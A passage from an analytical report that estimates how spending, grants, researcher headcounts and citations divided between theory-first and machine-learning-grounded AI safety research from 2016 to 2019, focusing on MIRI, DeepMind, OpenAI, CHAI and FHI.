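The comparison also depends on the assumed cost of $300,000 per company researcher. At that cost, MIRI spent $240,000 more than the three companies in 2016. If the same number of researchers had cost 15% more, or $345,000 each, the two sides would have spent the same amount. Nobody outside the companies knew their costs to within 15%, so it isn't possible to tell from this evidence whether MIRI or the companies spent more that year.

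The $1.21 million for other technical projects therefore matters a good deal. Nearly all of it came from FLI's 2015 grants, whose project descriptions are detailed enough to classify as ML-grounded or theory-first. Thomas Dietterich's project at Oregon State University was ML-grounded. He planned to build learning systems that detect things their designers hadn't anticipated. Owain Evans's project at Oxford, on inferring what people want from their choices even though those choices are often irrational, was also ML-grounded. Fallenstein's project at MIRI was theory-first. It proposed toy models of agents that don't resist correction, and "formal foundations" for agents that are part of the world they reason about.

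Classifying projects by employer would put one at the University of Cambridge in the wrong group. The project used proof-checking software to study how an agent could trust a modified version of itself, a problem taken directly from MIRI's agenda. Peter Asaro's study of who is legally liable when a machine does harm belongs in "neither". Farquhar estimated that the MIRI and Cambridge projects together accounted for only about $100,000 of the roughly $1.25 million that FLI's technical grantees spent in 2016.

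But most of the remainder wasn't deep learning. FLI had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Open Philanthropy thought the small budgets might have led some strong applicants from leading institutions to withdraw, and that this could partly explain why deep learning was somewhat under-represented. Several funded projects were about formal proofs of software or the ethics of automated planning. A strict coder would put some of these in "neither", which would narrow the ML-grounded lead in 2016.

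Farquhar's 2017 forecast is less reliable than the other three totals. He called it "a very loose guess", and he had to estimate how fast new centres would hire without having interviewed them. The forecast may also measure research poorly, because he thought the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, might account for more than 10% of all spending.

### Spending in 2018 and 2019

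Larks's annual surveys give spending figures for the main nonprofits and CHAI for 2018 and 2019. The nonprofit Ought ran experiments with human participants on question-splitting, which Christiano's amplification method depends on.

| Spending, $ million | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 3.75 | 6.0 |
| CHAI | 1.45 | 2.0 |
| Ought | 0.5 | 1.0 |

MIRI spent about twice as much as CHAI and Ought combined in both years. This comparison uses actual spending, and planned budgets would have given different figures. In late 2018, MIRI expected to spend about $4.8 million in 2019, but it spent 25% more.

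This table leaves out every safety researcher at DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain, and without them theory-first work was still ahead in 2019. Their cost is unknown, so the useful calculation is the break-even number of company researchers, at which the two groups' spending would be equal. MIRI outspent CHAI and Ought by $3 million in 2019. At $300,000 each, ten company researchers would close that gap. In 2018 the gap was $1.8 million, and six would have closed it.

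This calculation treats all of MIRI's spending as theory-first. Let *s* be the share that really was, and *c* the cost of a company researcher in millions of dollars. The break-even number of researchers for 2019 is then

$$n = \frac{6.0\,s - 3.0}{c}$$

If all of MIRI's spending was theory-first (*s* = 1) and each researcher cost $300,000 (*c* = 0.3), it would take 10 researchers to cancel MIRI's lead (*n* = 10). At $200,000 each it would take 15, and at $500,000 it would take 6. The theory-first share of MIRI's spending matters even more than the cost per researcher. If the share was three quarters, five researchers at $300,000 would be enough, and if it was half, MIRI would have no lead.

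The value of *s* was probably below 1, because MIRI planned to use its 2019 grant for a summer fellows programme, internships and workshops for computer scientists as well as research, and some of that was recruitment. MIRI had also announced in late 2018 that it would keep most new results private unless it had a specific reason to publish them, so outsiders can't estimate *s* by reading its papers. Even a full set of accounts would list salaries and rent but not what the researchers worked on.

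### Open Philanthropy's grants

Grants from a single funder avoid some of these problems. Open Philanthropy funded both kinds of work and published the amounts, usually with a short description of each grant's purpose. The table below lists its main grants for technical work from 2015 to 2019. The second count shows how another coder might reasonably classify each one.

| Awarded | Recipient | Amount | Main count | Second count |
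|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2015 | FLI, for regranting | $1,186,000 | Divided by project | Left out |
| Aug 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 for 1 year | Half theory-first, half mixed | Theory-first |
| Aug 2016 | CHAI | $5,555,550 over 5 years | ML-grounded | Mixed |
| Mar 2017 | OpenAI | $30,000,000 over 3 years | Safety share ML-grounded, the rest neither | All ML-grounded |
| May 2017 | Stanford (Percy Liang) | $1,337,600 over 4 years | ML-grounded | Same |
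| Jul 2017 | MILA and McGill | $2,400,000 over 4 years | ML-grounded | Same |
| Oct 2017 | UC Berkeley (Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan) | $1,450,016 over 4 years | ML-grounded | Same |
| Oct 2017 | MIRI | $3,750,000 over 3 years | Theory-first | Partly mixed |
| 2018 | AI fellows | $1,245,000 | ML-grounded | Neither |
| Feb 2019 | MIRI | $2,652,500 over 2 years | Theory-first | Partly mixed |
| 2019 | AI fellows | $2,325,000 | ML-grounded | Neither |
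| 2019 | UC Berkeley | $1,111,000 | ML-grounded | Same |

Some of these grants are easy to code. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research* describes a plan to study how robots misbehave when their designers specify the wrong objective, a standard ML-grounded problem. The Montréal money went to Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, and to Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup at McGill University, all machine learning researchers. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* describes support for Liang, also a machine learning professor, and three graduate students. Open Philanthropy lists the second Berkeley grant as "AI Safety Research", and its ML-grounded code is based on its similarity to the first.

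MIRI's 2016 grant is harder to classify. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* lists it as general support, but MIRI (2016) announced that it would fund both the agent foundations and machine learning agendas. MIRI was then dividing its time about equally between the two, so half the grant is coded as mixed. The separate machine learning agenda had ended by the time of the 2017 and 2019 grants, so theory-first is the better main code for them. MIRI planned to spend some of the 2017 money on research engineers as well as researchers and support staff, so a second coder could classify part of it differently.

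CHAI is even harder to classify, since its planned topics ranged from machine learning to philosophy. The main count includes it as ML-grounded because most of its output was about machine learning. The fellowships, whose amounts Open Philanthropy lists, supported doctoral students in AI and machine learning. The second count excludes the fellowships because some of these students may have done little work on catastrophic risk.

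Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 grant to FLI added to another funder's money for 37 projects, so it is unclear how to code it. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) estimates that only about eight of the projects would not have been funded without the grant. A coder could simply divide the grant among all 37, but one measuring what the money changed should count only those eight, which Open Philanthropy chose not to name to avoid harming anyone's reputation.

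Excluding FLI, MIRI's three grants total $6.9 million and the ML-grounded grants total $15.4 million, not counting any of OpenAI's $30 million. Without the fellowships, the ML-grounded total falls to $11.9 million, still well above MIRI's. The gap already existed at the end of 2016, when CHAI had been promised more than $5.5 million and MIRI $500,000.

The result depends on how CHAI's grant is classified. If the whole grant counted as theory-first, which few people would defend, theory-first work would have $12.5 million and machine-learning-based work $9.9 million. About 9% of the OpenAI grant would then have to count as safety money for the two groups to be equal. Open Philanthropy later gave CHAI another $200,000, which is too little to matter whichever group it is assigned to.

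These totals cover only Open Philanthropy's grants, so they understate MIRI's funding. In 2015 MIRI had an income of $1.6 million without any direct grant from Open Philanthropy. In 2017 Open Philanthropy aimed to cover about half of MIRI's annual budget, but MIRI grew so fast that the 2017 grant, worth $1.25 million a year, covered only a third of its spending in 2018. Another grant in 2019 brought the share to about 43% that year. Individual donors and other funders paid the rest. CHAI had other backers too, including the Leverhulme Trust, which had promised Russell about $1.5 million over ten years.

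### How much of OpenAI's $30 million was for safety?

The OpenAI grant is more than four times the size of MIRI's three grants combined, so how much of it to count as safety research is the biggest decision in the table. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) says that most of OpenAI's work was on advancing AI research, and that the case for the grant rested mainly on a partnership that put Karnofsky on OpenAI's board. The full $30 million therefore shouldn't count as safety research, but some of it should, because OpenAI employed safety researchers and had first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research.

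A break-even value avoids having to guess. MIRI's 2016 and 2017 grants together come to $4.25 million, and

$$\frac{4.25}{30} \approx 0.14$$

so OpenAI's grant outweighs them only if more than about 14% of it counts as safety money. Leaving out the mixed half of the 2016 grant lowers the figure to 13%. Including MIRI's 2019 grant raises it to 23%.

The break-even value, 14% of the grant, is about $1.4 million a year for three years, enough for nearly five researchers at $300,000 each. Farquhar estimated that OpenAI spent $450,000 on safety work in 2016 and forecast the same for 2017. If spending had stayed at that level for the whole grant, it would have totalled $1.35 million, or 4.5% of the grant, and MIRI would be ahead. OpenAI would have needed to roughly triple its safety spending to reach the break-even value.

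Even tripling it might not be enough, because this calculation attributes every dollar OpenAI spent on safety to Open Philanthropy, though OpenAI had other large sources of income. A stricter coder would assume that the same share of the grant went to safety as of the rest of OpenAI's budget. If that share was 10%, the grant contributed $3 million to safety, which is less than MIRI's $4.25 million, regardless of how many researchers the 10% employed.

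The 14% break-even value compares only two organisations, so it doesn't show which kind of research Open Philanthropy funded more. ML-grounded work leads on the main count even if none of the OpenAI money was for safety. The break-even value is also sensitive to single decisions by a few people. In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but decided against it because it had doubts about the research. If it had made that grant instead of the $500,000 one, and the 2017 grant had stayed the same, MIRI's total would have been $6.75 million and the break-even value 22.5%.

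### What the money bought

The same amount of money paid for very different amounts of research depending on who spent it. Levine and Dragan each planned to spend about a fifth of their time on their Berkeley project, with four graduate students helping. If the students worked full-time, the grant paid for 4.4 full-time equivalents at about $82,000 each per year. By Farquhar's estimate, one company researcher cost as much as between three and four people at that rate. MIRI outspent CHAI and Ought by $3 million in 2019, which would pay for ten researchers at a company or about 36 at the Berkeley rate.

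These costs are low partly because universities pay for some of their professors' time and many of their buildings from other funds. FLI's projects appeared even cheaper. Many ran for three years on an average of around $60,000 a year, which is less than Open Philanthropy would have expected a single graduate student to cost. Open Philanthropy was surprised by this and planned to follow up.

Farquhar warned that a researcher who moved from a lightly funded nonprofit to OpenAI would cost roughly ten times as much in his figures without necessarily doing ten times as much work. Several researchers made such moves in 2016, so part of the growth he recorded that year came from paying the same people more. He also allowed that a researcher might be ten times more valuable at DeepMind than elsewhere, which would make the higher figure about right.

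This warning applies less to MIRI than one might expect. Its 2016 budget of $1.75 million comes to $250,000 for each of the seven research fellows it had at the end of the year, not far below the $300,000 that Farquhar assumed for companies. MIRI's researchers didn't necessarily earn close to that much. Farquhar's figure for MIRI's "technical" work in 2015, $1.65 million, equals the institute's total expenses for that year, so it includes the people who ran the office and raised money. Under a plan that MIRI gave Open Philanthropy in 2016, a budget of $3 million to $4 million a year would have paid for nine core researchers, four to eight supporting ones, and staff for operations, fundraising and security.

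Some grants for safety research also fund work that would have happened anyway. After reviewing FLI's programme, Open Philanthropy became more concerned that some applicants described their existing work as relevant to AI safety and then continued it unchanged. Riedel and Steinhardt argued over the same problem with papers, and with grants too it probably inflates the ML-grounded total more than the theory-first one.

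## Counting researchers at laboratories and nonprofits

Counting people avoids the differences in pay and overheads that distort spending totals. It also helps check the spending comparison for 2019, which depends on how many safety researchers the companies employed. But the companies didn't publish lists of who worked on safety, so a headcount for them has to start from names found in scattered sources.

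### From names to a range

The count starts with a list of everyone who might have been working on safety on a single chosen date, compiled from archived team pages, papers and hiring announcements. The share of each person's working time that went to safety is then estimated, and each person is coded under the same rule as papers and grants. Adding up the shares gives full-time equivalents (FTEs), reported as the lowest and highest totals the evidence allows. For example, a team with three full-time safety researchers and two more who each spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time on safety comes to 3.5 to 4.5 FTEs.

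The choice of date matters when a team is growing quickly, as DeepMind's was in late 2016, when Business Insider reported three new hires. A team that has one researcher all year and adds three on 1 December has four researchers on 31 December, but has done only 1.25 researcher-years of work since January. A year-end count better shows where the field was heading, while researcher-years are a better match for annual spending.

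Using one date for every organisation also prevents double counting. According to 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, Jan Leike did a brief postdoc at FHI before becoming a research scientist at DeepMind. Anyone who combined an FHI team page from summer 2016 with DeepMind's staff that December could count him twice.

Archived team pages are the best place to start because they carry dates, but a page listing a company's whole staff rarely shows who worked on safety. Hiring announcements vary in how much they reveal about a person's work. When OpenAI announced in 2016 that Dario Amodei had joined from Google Brain, it mentioned his part in *Concrete Problems*, a good hint that he would work on safety. *Team update*, by Tang, Clark and Brockman, simply lists seven former interns who had become full-time employees, including Paul Christiano. Christiano's papers show that he worked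 on safety, but a count of employees alone would have missed him while he was an intern.

Estimating how much of their time researchers spent on safety is the least reliable step. For his 2016 figures, published by AI Impacts, Farquhar could ask some of them. A coder working years later usually can't, and should try a low and a high share of time for anyone who published on both safety and other topics.

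### The end of 2016

Farquhar counted seven research fellows at MIRI at the end of 2016 and estimated 3 to 4 full-time equivalents (FTEs) at DeepMind. He wrote that OpenAI and Google Brain "probably have 0.5-1.5 FTEs". He based the DeepMind figure on anecdotes about hiring, and the company had not confirmed it.

It isn't clear whether the last range covers the two companies together or applies to each of them. If it covers both together, the three companies had 3.5 to 5.5 FTE, and MIRI's share of the total was between

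$$\frac{7}{7+5.5} = 56\% \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{7}{7+3.5} = 67\%$$

If it applies to each, the companies had 4 to 7 FTE and MIRI's share was 50% to 64%.

Farquhar's spending estimates help to settle this. He allowed for 1.5 researchers at OpenAI, and his total for the three companies leaves $150,000 for Google Brain, or 0.5 researchers at his rate. Since 0.5 and 1.5 are the two ends of his range, the three companies probably had 5 to 6 FTE, and MIRI's share was 54% to 58%.

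That majority is narrow, and it depends on treating all seven fellows as theory-first. If MIRI was still splitting its time equally between its two agendas, 3.5 of the seven go in the "mixed" column. The companies' five or six ML-grounded researchers then outnumber MIRI's 3.5 theory-first ones, and MIRI leads only if its mixed work counts as theory-first. The count of seven also leaves out any assistants on fixed terms, because MIRI used the title "research fellow" for permanent full-time researchers. But it could also overstate MIRI's research time, since Farquhar noted that MIRI did a significant amount of outreach, some of which presumably took up researchers' time.

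The comparison also leaves out most of the places where people were working. Farquhar found more than 50 organisations with explicit AI safety programmes in 2016, many of them universities with FLI grants. Their researchers are hard to count by name, because a professor with a small grant might have spent a few hours a week on the project and left the rest to a student, but Farquhar's spending figures allow a rough estimate. CHAI and the other technical projects outside MIRI and the companies spent about $1.21 million that year. That would pay for four researchers at $300,000 each, or about fifteen at the Berkeley project's $82,000 each. Fifteen is probably closer, since FLI's projects were unusually cheap.

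Adding 4 to 15 people lowers MIRI's share to between 25% and 44%. Not all of those people were ML-grounded, and some coders would exclude several of them. The total still omits FHI's technical researchers. These counts therefore support the claim that MIRI had more researchers than the three companies combined at the end of 2016, but not that it had most of the field's researchers.

### AI Watch

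Rice's public database, *AI Watch*, tracks people and organisations working on AI safety. By its last update in May 2023, it held 7,982 positions. Each entry links a person to an organisation and ideally gives a start date, an end date and a subject. Timelines Wiki dates the project to the end of 2017, so Rice and the other contributors had to reconstruct the earlier years.

The database lacks much of the information needed for a headcount. About 15% of the positions have no start date and 73% have no end date. The subject is unknown for 98%, so the database can't be used to separate safety researchers from other staff. Rice warns on the site that the tables of dates and subjects won't be useful until someone fills in more of them.

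Ignoring that warning gives a count that is far too high. In the yearly table, 4,717 positions had started by the end of 2019 and 1,601 had ended, which leaves 3,116 apparently still held in a field with a few dozen full-time researchers. Most of the excess comes from people whose departures weren't recorded and people who never worked on safety. The database lists 326 people under OpenAI, including Elon Musk, and 178 under MIRI, including outside academics such as Stuart Russell and Robin Hanson. Many people also appear more than once. Christiano is listed under nine organisations and Leike under four.

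Some positions are missing. Leike appears under four organisations, but not under OpenAI, where he had been head of alignment since 2021. Ramana Kumar appears under MIRI, the University of Cambridge and the Australian research group Data61, but not under DeepMind, where he was based in 2019, according to MIRI (2019).

AI Watch is still a good index of names to look up. Its most useful part for this purpose is a short table matching research agendas to people, but the table also needs checking. It lists OpenAI as the organisation for Christiano's amplification agenda and includes Buck Shlegeris among the people, but Shlegeris worked at MIRI.

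Others have used the AI Watch database to estimate the size of the whole field, with very wide margins. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) cites an 80,000 Hours estimate, which drew on the database, that about 300 people were working to reduce existential risk from AI in 2022, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,500.

### The end of 2019

MIRI is the only one of the main organisations with a good count for the end of 2019. In its December fundraising post, MIRI reported that a hire due to start in February would bring its research team to 20, so it had 19 at the end of the year, or 18 without a person on a six-month trial. The team had gained eight people in two years, so it had 11 at the end of 2017. These figures include engineers but not office staff. The 2016 count of seven research fellows left out engineers, so part of the apparent growth since then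 comes from a change of definition. MIRI employed about 30 people in all, so counting everyone on its team page would overstate the research team by more than 50%.

Nineteen is best treated as a maximum for theory-first staff at MIRI, because not all 19 were doing theory-first work. Evan Hubinger, who had just joined, planned to work on keeping the goals of learned optimisers in line with their training under Christiano's amplification method. Edward Kmett was trying to make programming languages that are efficient and allow strong formal guarantees. Abram Demski reported moving away from traditional decision theory towards theories of learning. MIRI cautioned that such descriptions weren't representative of the whole team, and outsiders can't classify the rest because MIRI kept most of its results private.

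OpenAI published no count of its safety researchers. The April slides *Safety at OpenAI* (Irving, 2019) show four safety teams. Reflection worked on learning what people want by asking them questions, and Clarity worked on interpreting what goes on inside neural networks. Robustness studied what can go wrong even when the training objective is right, such as accidents during training. Foresight studied how neural networks change as they get larger.

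In an interview a year later, Danny Hernandez, who worked on the Foresight team, said that it was "mostly ex-physicists" and had three physicists (*Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress*, Koehler, Wiblin and Harris 2020). If three people were most of the team, it had no more than five members. No comparable evidence exists for the other teams. If each of those had two to five people, which is a guess, OpenAI had 9 to 20 safety researchers.

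Whether Foresight belongs in that total is debatable. The team found in one paper that language models improve smoothly and predictably as they are scaled up, which is useful to anyone who wants to build a bigger one. Hernandez argued that better predictions help with both safety and capabilities. He preferred to ask how much effort a team puts into making systems safe, and thought safety and capabilities work were hard to separate beyond that. A strict coder could put the whole team in "neither", which would leave OpenAI with 6 to 15.

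No count exists for DeepMind either, but a minimum can be estimated from the names of known researchers. These include Krakovna, Leike, Ortega and Kumar. Rice also lists five people alongside Leike under recursive reward modelling, a DeepMind agenda in which AI systems help people judge the work of other AI systems, which brings the total to nine. Excluding Shane Legg, a company founder with plenty of other work, and David Krueger, a doctoral student, leaves seven. Not all of them necessarily worked on safety full-time, so six FTE is a reasonable minimum.

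The upper limit has to allow for people who don't appear in these sources, because outsiders tend to guess low. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* originally put DeepMind and OpenAI at five researchers each in 2022, then doubled both figures after feedback from readers. An upper limit of 15 for DeepMind in 2019 is about twice the number of people named in the sources. It excludes staff who worked on robustness or verification with no stated link to advanced AI.

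CHAI's Berkeley branch had the equivalent of roughly 8 to 11 people working on alignment in 2018. Its spending rose by 38% in 2019, which would mean 11 to 15 people if staff time grew at the same rate. Spending can rise without new staff, so 8 to 15 is a safer estimate. For FHI, only researchers' names are available. Larks's survey of work from 2019 covers AI safety research there by Stuart Armstrong, Ryan Carey and Eric Drexler, and Owain Evans worked there too. A range of 3 to 8 allows for part-time work and for researchers who published nothing that year.

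| | End of 2016 | End of 2019 | Basis for 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 7 | 18–19 | MIRI's own figure |
| DeepMind | 3–4 | 6–15 | Names, with a guessed maximum |
| OpenAI | About 1.5 | 9–20 | Four teams, with a rough size for one |
| CHAI | No separate count | 8–15 | 2018 estimate and growth in spending |
| FHI | No count | 3–8 | Names, with a guessed maximum |

MIRI had between 24% and 42% of the researchers at these five organisations at the end of 2019. An informal tally from September 2018 is consistent with this. It included 37 researchers outside MIRI who focused on safety, plus 38 who worked on it part-time. MIRI's research team then had between 11 and 19 people, or 23% to 34% of the full-time total.

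The comparison over time is limited to MIRI, DeepMind and OpenAI. MIRI employed between 56% and 61% of the researchers counted at the three organizations in 2016, and between 34% and 56% in 2019. Its share probably fell, even though it more than doubled its research staff.

The estimates for DeepMind, OpenAI and CHAI add up to between 23 and 50 people, against at most 19 at MIRI, so ML-grounded work leads even if every uncertain figure is at its minimum. Leaving out Foresight and counting FHI as theory-first would reverse that lead, but only if all three estimates were also at or near their lowest values. With each at the middle of its range, ML-grounded researchers outnumbered MIRI's by about two to one.

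On these estimates, DeepMind and OpenAI together had at least 15 safety researchers in 2019, or 12 without Foresight. Both numbers are above the break-even value of ten at $300,000 per researcher, so theory-first work was probably behind on spending by then as well. At $200,000 per researcher, the break-even value was 15, which the first number only just reaches and the second does not.

### Job titles and students

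Counting only people called "researcher" or "research scientist" would miss some of the people who did safety research. Daniel Ziegler, a research engineer on OpenAI's safety team, told 80,000 Hours in a 2018 interview that he built prototypes of the researchers' ideas for training aligned systems and ran experiments to see what made them work better. ML-grounded research needs a lot of this engineering, so leaving out engineers would undercount the company teams more than MIRI's 2016 team of mathematicians and theorists.

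Catherine Olsson, interviewed alongside Ziegler, had moved from OpenAI to Google Brain as a "research software engineer". She worked on adversarial machine learning, which studies how someone can make a model fail, for example by changing an image too slightly for people to notice but enough that a classifier gets it wrong. Olsson said that if powerful systems resembled current ones, researchers would have to fix such problems first, though nothing in her title or her team's name suggests a concern with advanced AI. Her stated reason qualifies her own work for the count under the coding rule, but not the work of her colleagues, who may have had different reasons for studying the same problem.

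Job titles can also make a safety team look too big. MIRI's "research staff" included people with recruitment duties, such as Shlegeris, who handled questions about the workshops where MIRI found most of its hires. MIRI ran eight of these workshops in 2019. If organising them took half of one person's time, a careful count of researchers would be half an FTE lower.

Students cause larger errors because universities have so many of them. A table could list the team on Levine and Dragan's Berkeley project as six people, as 4.4 FTE if the students were full-time, or as 2.4 FTE if classes and teaching took up half the students' time.

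Headcounts also depend on the time of year. CHAI took interns over the summer and new doctoral students in August, so it could look considerably bigger in late August than in May. Counting everyone on 31 December leaves out the summer interns and the months of work they did. A count meant to match annual spending should include interns for the months they were there.

### When a researcher changes jobs

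Farquhar reported that several key researchers moved from MIRI, FLI and FHI to DeepMind and OpenAI in 2016. Such moves affect headcounts, budget totals and actual influence differently.

Suppose a field has seven researchers at a nonprofit and five at companies. One of the seven, who costs the nonprofit $30,000 a year, moves to a company where the cost is $300,000, the tenfold increase Farquhar warned about. The field still has twelve researchers, but the nonprofit's share of them falls from 58% to 50%. The field's annual spending rises by $270,000, nearly the cost of another company researcher. If the researcher keeps working on the same problem in the same way, the amounts of theory-first and machine-learning-based work haven't changed.

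The move could leave influence unchanged or change it by far more than one person's work. If the researcher persuades three new colleagues to take up a theory-first problem, theory-first influence grows even though the nonprofit's headcount shrinks. If the company wants results on its current systems and the researcher drops the old problem, theory-first influence falls, and the headcount by employer correctly shows the loss. Leike's move is hard to place between these cases. He helped write the backflip paper at DeepMind, but FHI already had people working on reinforcement learning with human feedback, and he might have done similar work there with less computing power.

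People also moved in the other direction. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked on OpenAI's bot for the video game Dota 2, joined MIRI as a software engineer. His move added a person to the safety total, because the Dota project aimed to make AI more capable. Hubinger had interned at OpenAI before joining MIRI, and the amplification method he planned to work on came from Christiano's research at OpenAI. Counting staff by employer would class him as a theory-first researcher, even though an ML-grounded programme had helped set his research problem.

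## Counting papers and citations

Citation totals depend heavily on which papers are counted and when the counting stops. They still look more objective than guesses about salaries or team sizes, because anyone can use papers' dates and reference lists to check who cited whom and when.

### From a list of papers to a score

The number of safety papers an analyst counts depends heavily on the definition of safety, as two studies of conference papers from 2020 to 2025 show. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used a broad definition that included robustness and methods for explaining a model's outputs. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, limited the term to highly capable systems and to dangers such as misuse and loss of control. Of the 1,882 papers in Silva's set that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety, only 27% met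 the narrower definition.

Paper counts also depend on where an analyst looks. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two indexes of mostly peer-reviewed research, then followed references from 11 influential papers to find work that the indexes lacked. They found 383 papers, and the largest group was about noisy data and outliers. They left out online forums and warned that they had probably missed important preprints. *Concrete Problems* and *Logical Induction* both came out as preprints, so a similar search could easily miss the best-known paper on either side. The coding rule set out earlier is a better filter for comparing the two groups because it requires a public link to risks from advanced AI, regardless of where a paper appeared.

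The next step is to collect citations by the year of the citing paper. Google Scholar lists the works that cite a paper and can limit the list to a range of years, so an analyst can stop at 2019. The lists need some checking by hand. Riedel and Deibel used software to collect their counts from Google Scholar and noticed a couple of cases where one paper had been confused with another.

Many papers come from several organisations. Fractional credit divides a paper and its citations equally among them, so OpenAI and DeepMind would get half each for the backflip paper. This changes the ranking of organisations but not the comparison between the groups, since both halves count as ML-grounded work. Fractional credit matters more when a paper's organisations belong to different groups. If MIRI, FHI and OpenAI share the paper on learned optimisation, sorting by employer gives a third of its citations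 to theory-first work, while the coding rule puts all of them under "mixed".

Finally, the counts need adjusting for field and age. Machine learning papers usually collect more citations than papers on logic, and older papers have had more time than new ones. A field-normalised citation score divides a paper's citations by the average for papers from the same field and year:

$$s = \frac{c}{\bar{c}_{f,y}}$$

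Here *c* is the number of citations the paper had by the end of 2019, and the denominator is the average by that date for papers in field *f* from year *y*. A score of 1 is average. To get an organisation's total, an analyst divides each paper's score by the number of organisations behind it and adds up the results.

The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Machine learning paper, 2017 | Logic paper, 2016 |
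|---|---|---|
| Citations by the end of 2019 | 300 | 24 |
| Average for its field and year | 25 | 3 |
| Normalised score | 12 | 8 |
| Organisations behind it | 2 | 1 |
| Score for each organisation | 6 | 8 |

The machine learning paper has 12.5 times as many citations, but its normalised score is only 1.5 times as high. With fractional credit, the organisation behind the logic paper ranks above each of the other two organisations.

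That result depends on classifying the second paper as logic. If the analyst compared it with AI papers from 2016, and those averaged 20 citations, its score would fall from 8 to 1.2. *Logical Induction* poses this problem in practice, because a coder could reasonably place it in logic, probability or AI. The sensible course is to calculate the score for each plausible field and check whether the ranking changes.

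Averages can also be misleading because a few papers receive a large share of all citations. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, found that the most-cited paper in the research they examined on interpreting neural networks had more than twice as many citations as the next. Such a paper raises the average and makes ordinary papers look worse by comparison. Ranking papers by percentile within their field and year, such as the top 10% or top 1%, avoids this problem.

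Adjusting for age also requires the date of a paper's first public version. An analyst who used the database's 2020 date for *Cheating Death in Damascus* would compare its three years of citations with a few months of citations for other papers, which would make the paper look far more successful than it was.

### Riedel and Deibel's database

The database that Riedel and Deibel released in 2020 is the closest thing to a ready-made set of papers. They aimed for nearly complete coverage of research in traditional formats, such as journal articles and preprints, from 17 organisations that focused at least partly on the safety of transformative AI. For 2016 to 2020, they collected about 360 such items, some of them on forecasting or governance. The database also has about 570 other items, including older papers and blog posts, but covers these less completely.

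They credited an organisation with a paper if an author listed it as an affiliation or if the paper acknowledged its funding, and split the credit equally among such organisations. A funder could therefore get as much credit as the laboratory whose staff did the work.

The motivation test, which excluded papers that would probably have existed without any concern about transformative AI, favoured theory-first research. Riedel and Deibel generally kept papers on the foundations of decision theory for advanced AI and dropped papers on the safety of self-driving cars. Even so, they named CHAI, FHI, DeepMind and OpenAI, but not MIRI, as the largest contributors to technical safety research. The ranking is by organisation, not content, so CHAI's total includes mixed papers such as the one on the cooperative game, and FHI's researchers did both kinds of work. The ranking is still fair evidence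 that the organisations doing mostly ML-grounded work produced more papers than MIRI.

Citation totals were even more uneven across organisations, so Riedel and Deibel had to add zoomed-in versions of their citation charts to make the smaller values visible.

Riedel and Deibel warned readers not to take these counts too seriously, calling the drawbacks of counting papers or citations "massive". They wrote that citations measure, at best, how much people discuss a paper, and that the most discussed topics on Twitter aren't the most important ones either. They added that papers on the edge of the subject, such as those on interpreting deep learning, have wider audiences and can dominate a ranking. Leaving out a handful of borderline papers could therefore change how the organisations rank.

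They also couldn't explain why their count of technical papers from the 17 organisations fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020. Some of the drop probably came from papers that the organisations hadn't yet reported, but work on governance and forecasting showed no such fall. The unexplained drop lowered their confidence in the data enough that they didn't chart each organisation's output over time. Their published analysis therefore doesn't show whether or when any organisation overtook MIRI.

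Jacob Steinhardt complained that the database's coverage favoured large organisations over individual researchers. It had missed a Dan Hendrycks paper on how well image classifiers work on corrupted pictures, which he said would have topped the 2019 citation list "by a wide margin". He thought Hendrycks and Aditi Raghunathan, another student, would be at or near the top in most years if the database included all their safety-relevant work.

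Riedel replied that the bias was towards safety organisations of any size, though he thought that, if anything, it favoured small ones, because they were more likely to answer his emails. He agreed that it was unfair to unaffiliated researchers, but he and Deibel had found only two efficient ways to find papers: asking organisations for lists and taking references from review articles. Steinhardt suggested following citations from well-known papers and looking at researchers' own web pages. Riedel had tried both, but found too few new papers to justify the time. He added the papers that Steinhardt named, though he expected them to be removed in a later review.

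For 2019, the database has 92 technical papers in traditional formats, only 19 of them from outside the 17 organisations. The true number of outside papers was surely higher. Steinhardt's examples were all machine learning researchers, so including the missing papers would mostly add to the ML-grounded side, which was already ahead. The objection therefore gives no reason to doubt which side produced more papers, but it makes the size of the lead very uncertain.

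### Citations before and after 2019

*Concrete Problems*, by Amodei and colleagues, had 3,661 citations on Google Scholar by August 2025. That total is a poor guide to the paper's influence before 2020, because the field that cites it has grown so much since then. Silva found 2,182 safety papers at ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, and 2,022 of them appeared in 2023 or later. If the same proportion of safety papers had cited *Concrete Problems* every year, about 93% of its citations from this group would date from 2023 or later.

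Citation counts are a less reliable measure for the backflip paper, because companies now use versions of its method to train chatbots. People who write about language models often cite it, including many with no interest in the safety of advanced AI. When Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh used citation counts to pick out influential work on keeping AI systems under control, one of their two choices was a paper on training language models to follow instructions with human feedback. The success of that approach gave the 2017 paper a large new audience, but it doesn't show that many researchers had changed direction because of the paper by 2019.

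No survey of the field seems to have published citation counts fixed at the end of 2019 for its best-known works. *AI safety* (2020), an attempt at a statistical picture of the field, noted that there were already literature reviews but that a quantitative look at the research was missing. Anyone who wants the comparison therefore has to collect the counts by hand, citing year by citing year. These six works would make a reasonable sample:

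| Work | Code | First public | Years to collect citations by the end of 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Corrigibility* | Theory-first | October 2014 | 5.2 |
| *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | Mixed | June 2016 | 3.5 |
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | ML-grounded | June 2016 | 3.5 |
| *Logical Induction* | Theory-first | September 2016 | 3.3 |
| *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* | ML-grounded | June 2017 | 2.5 |
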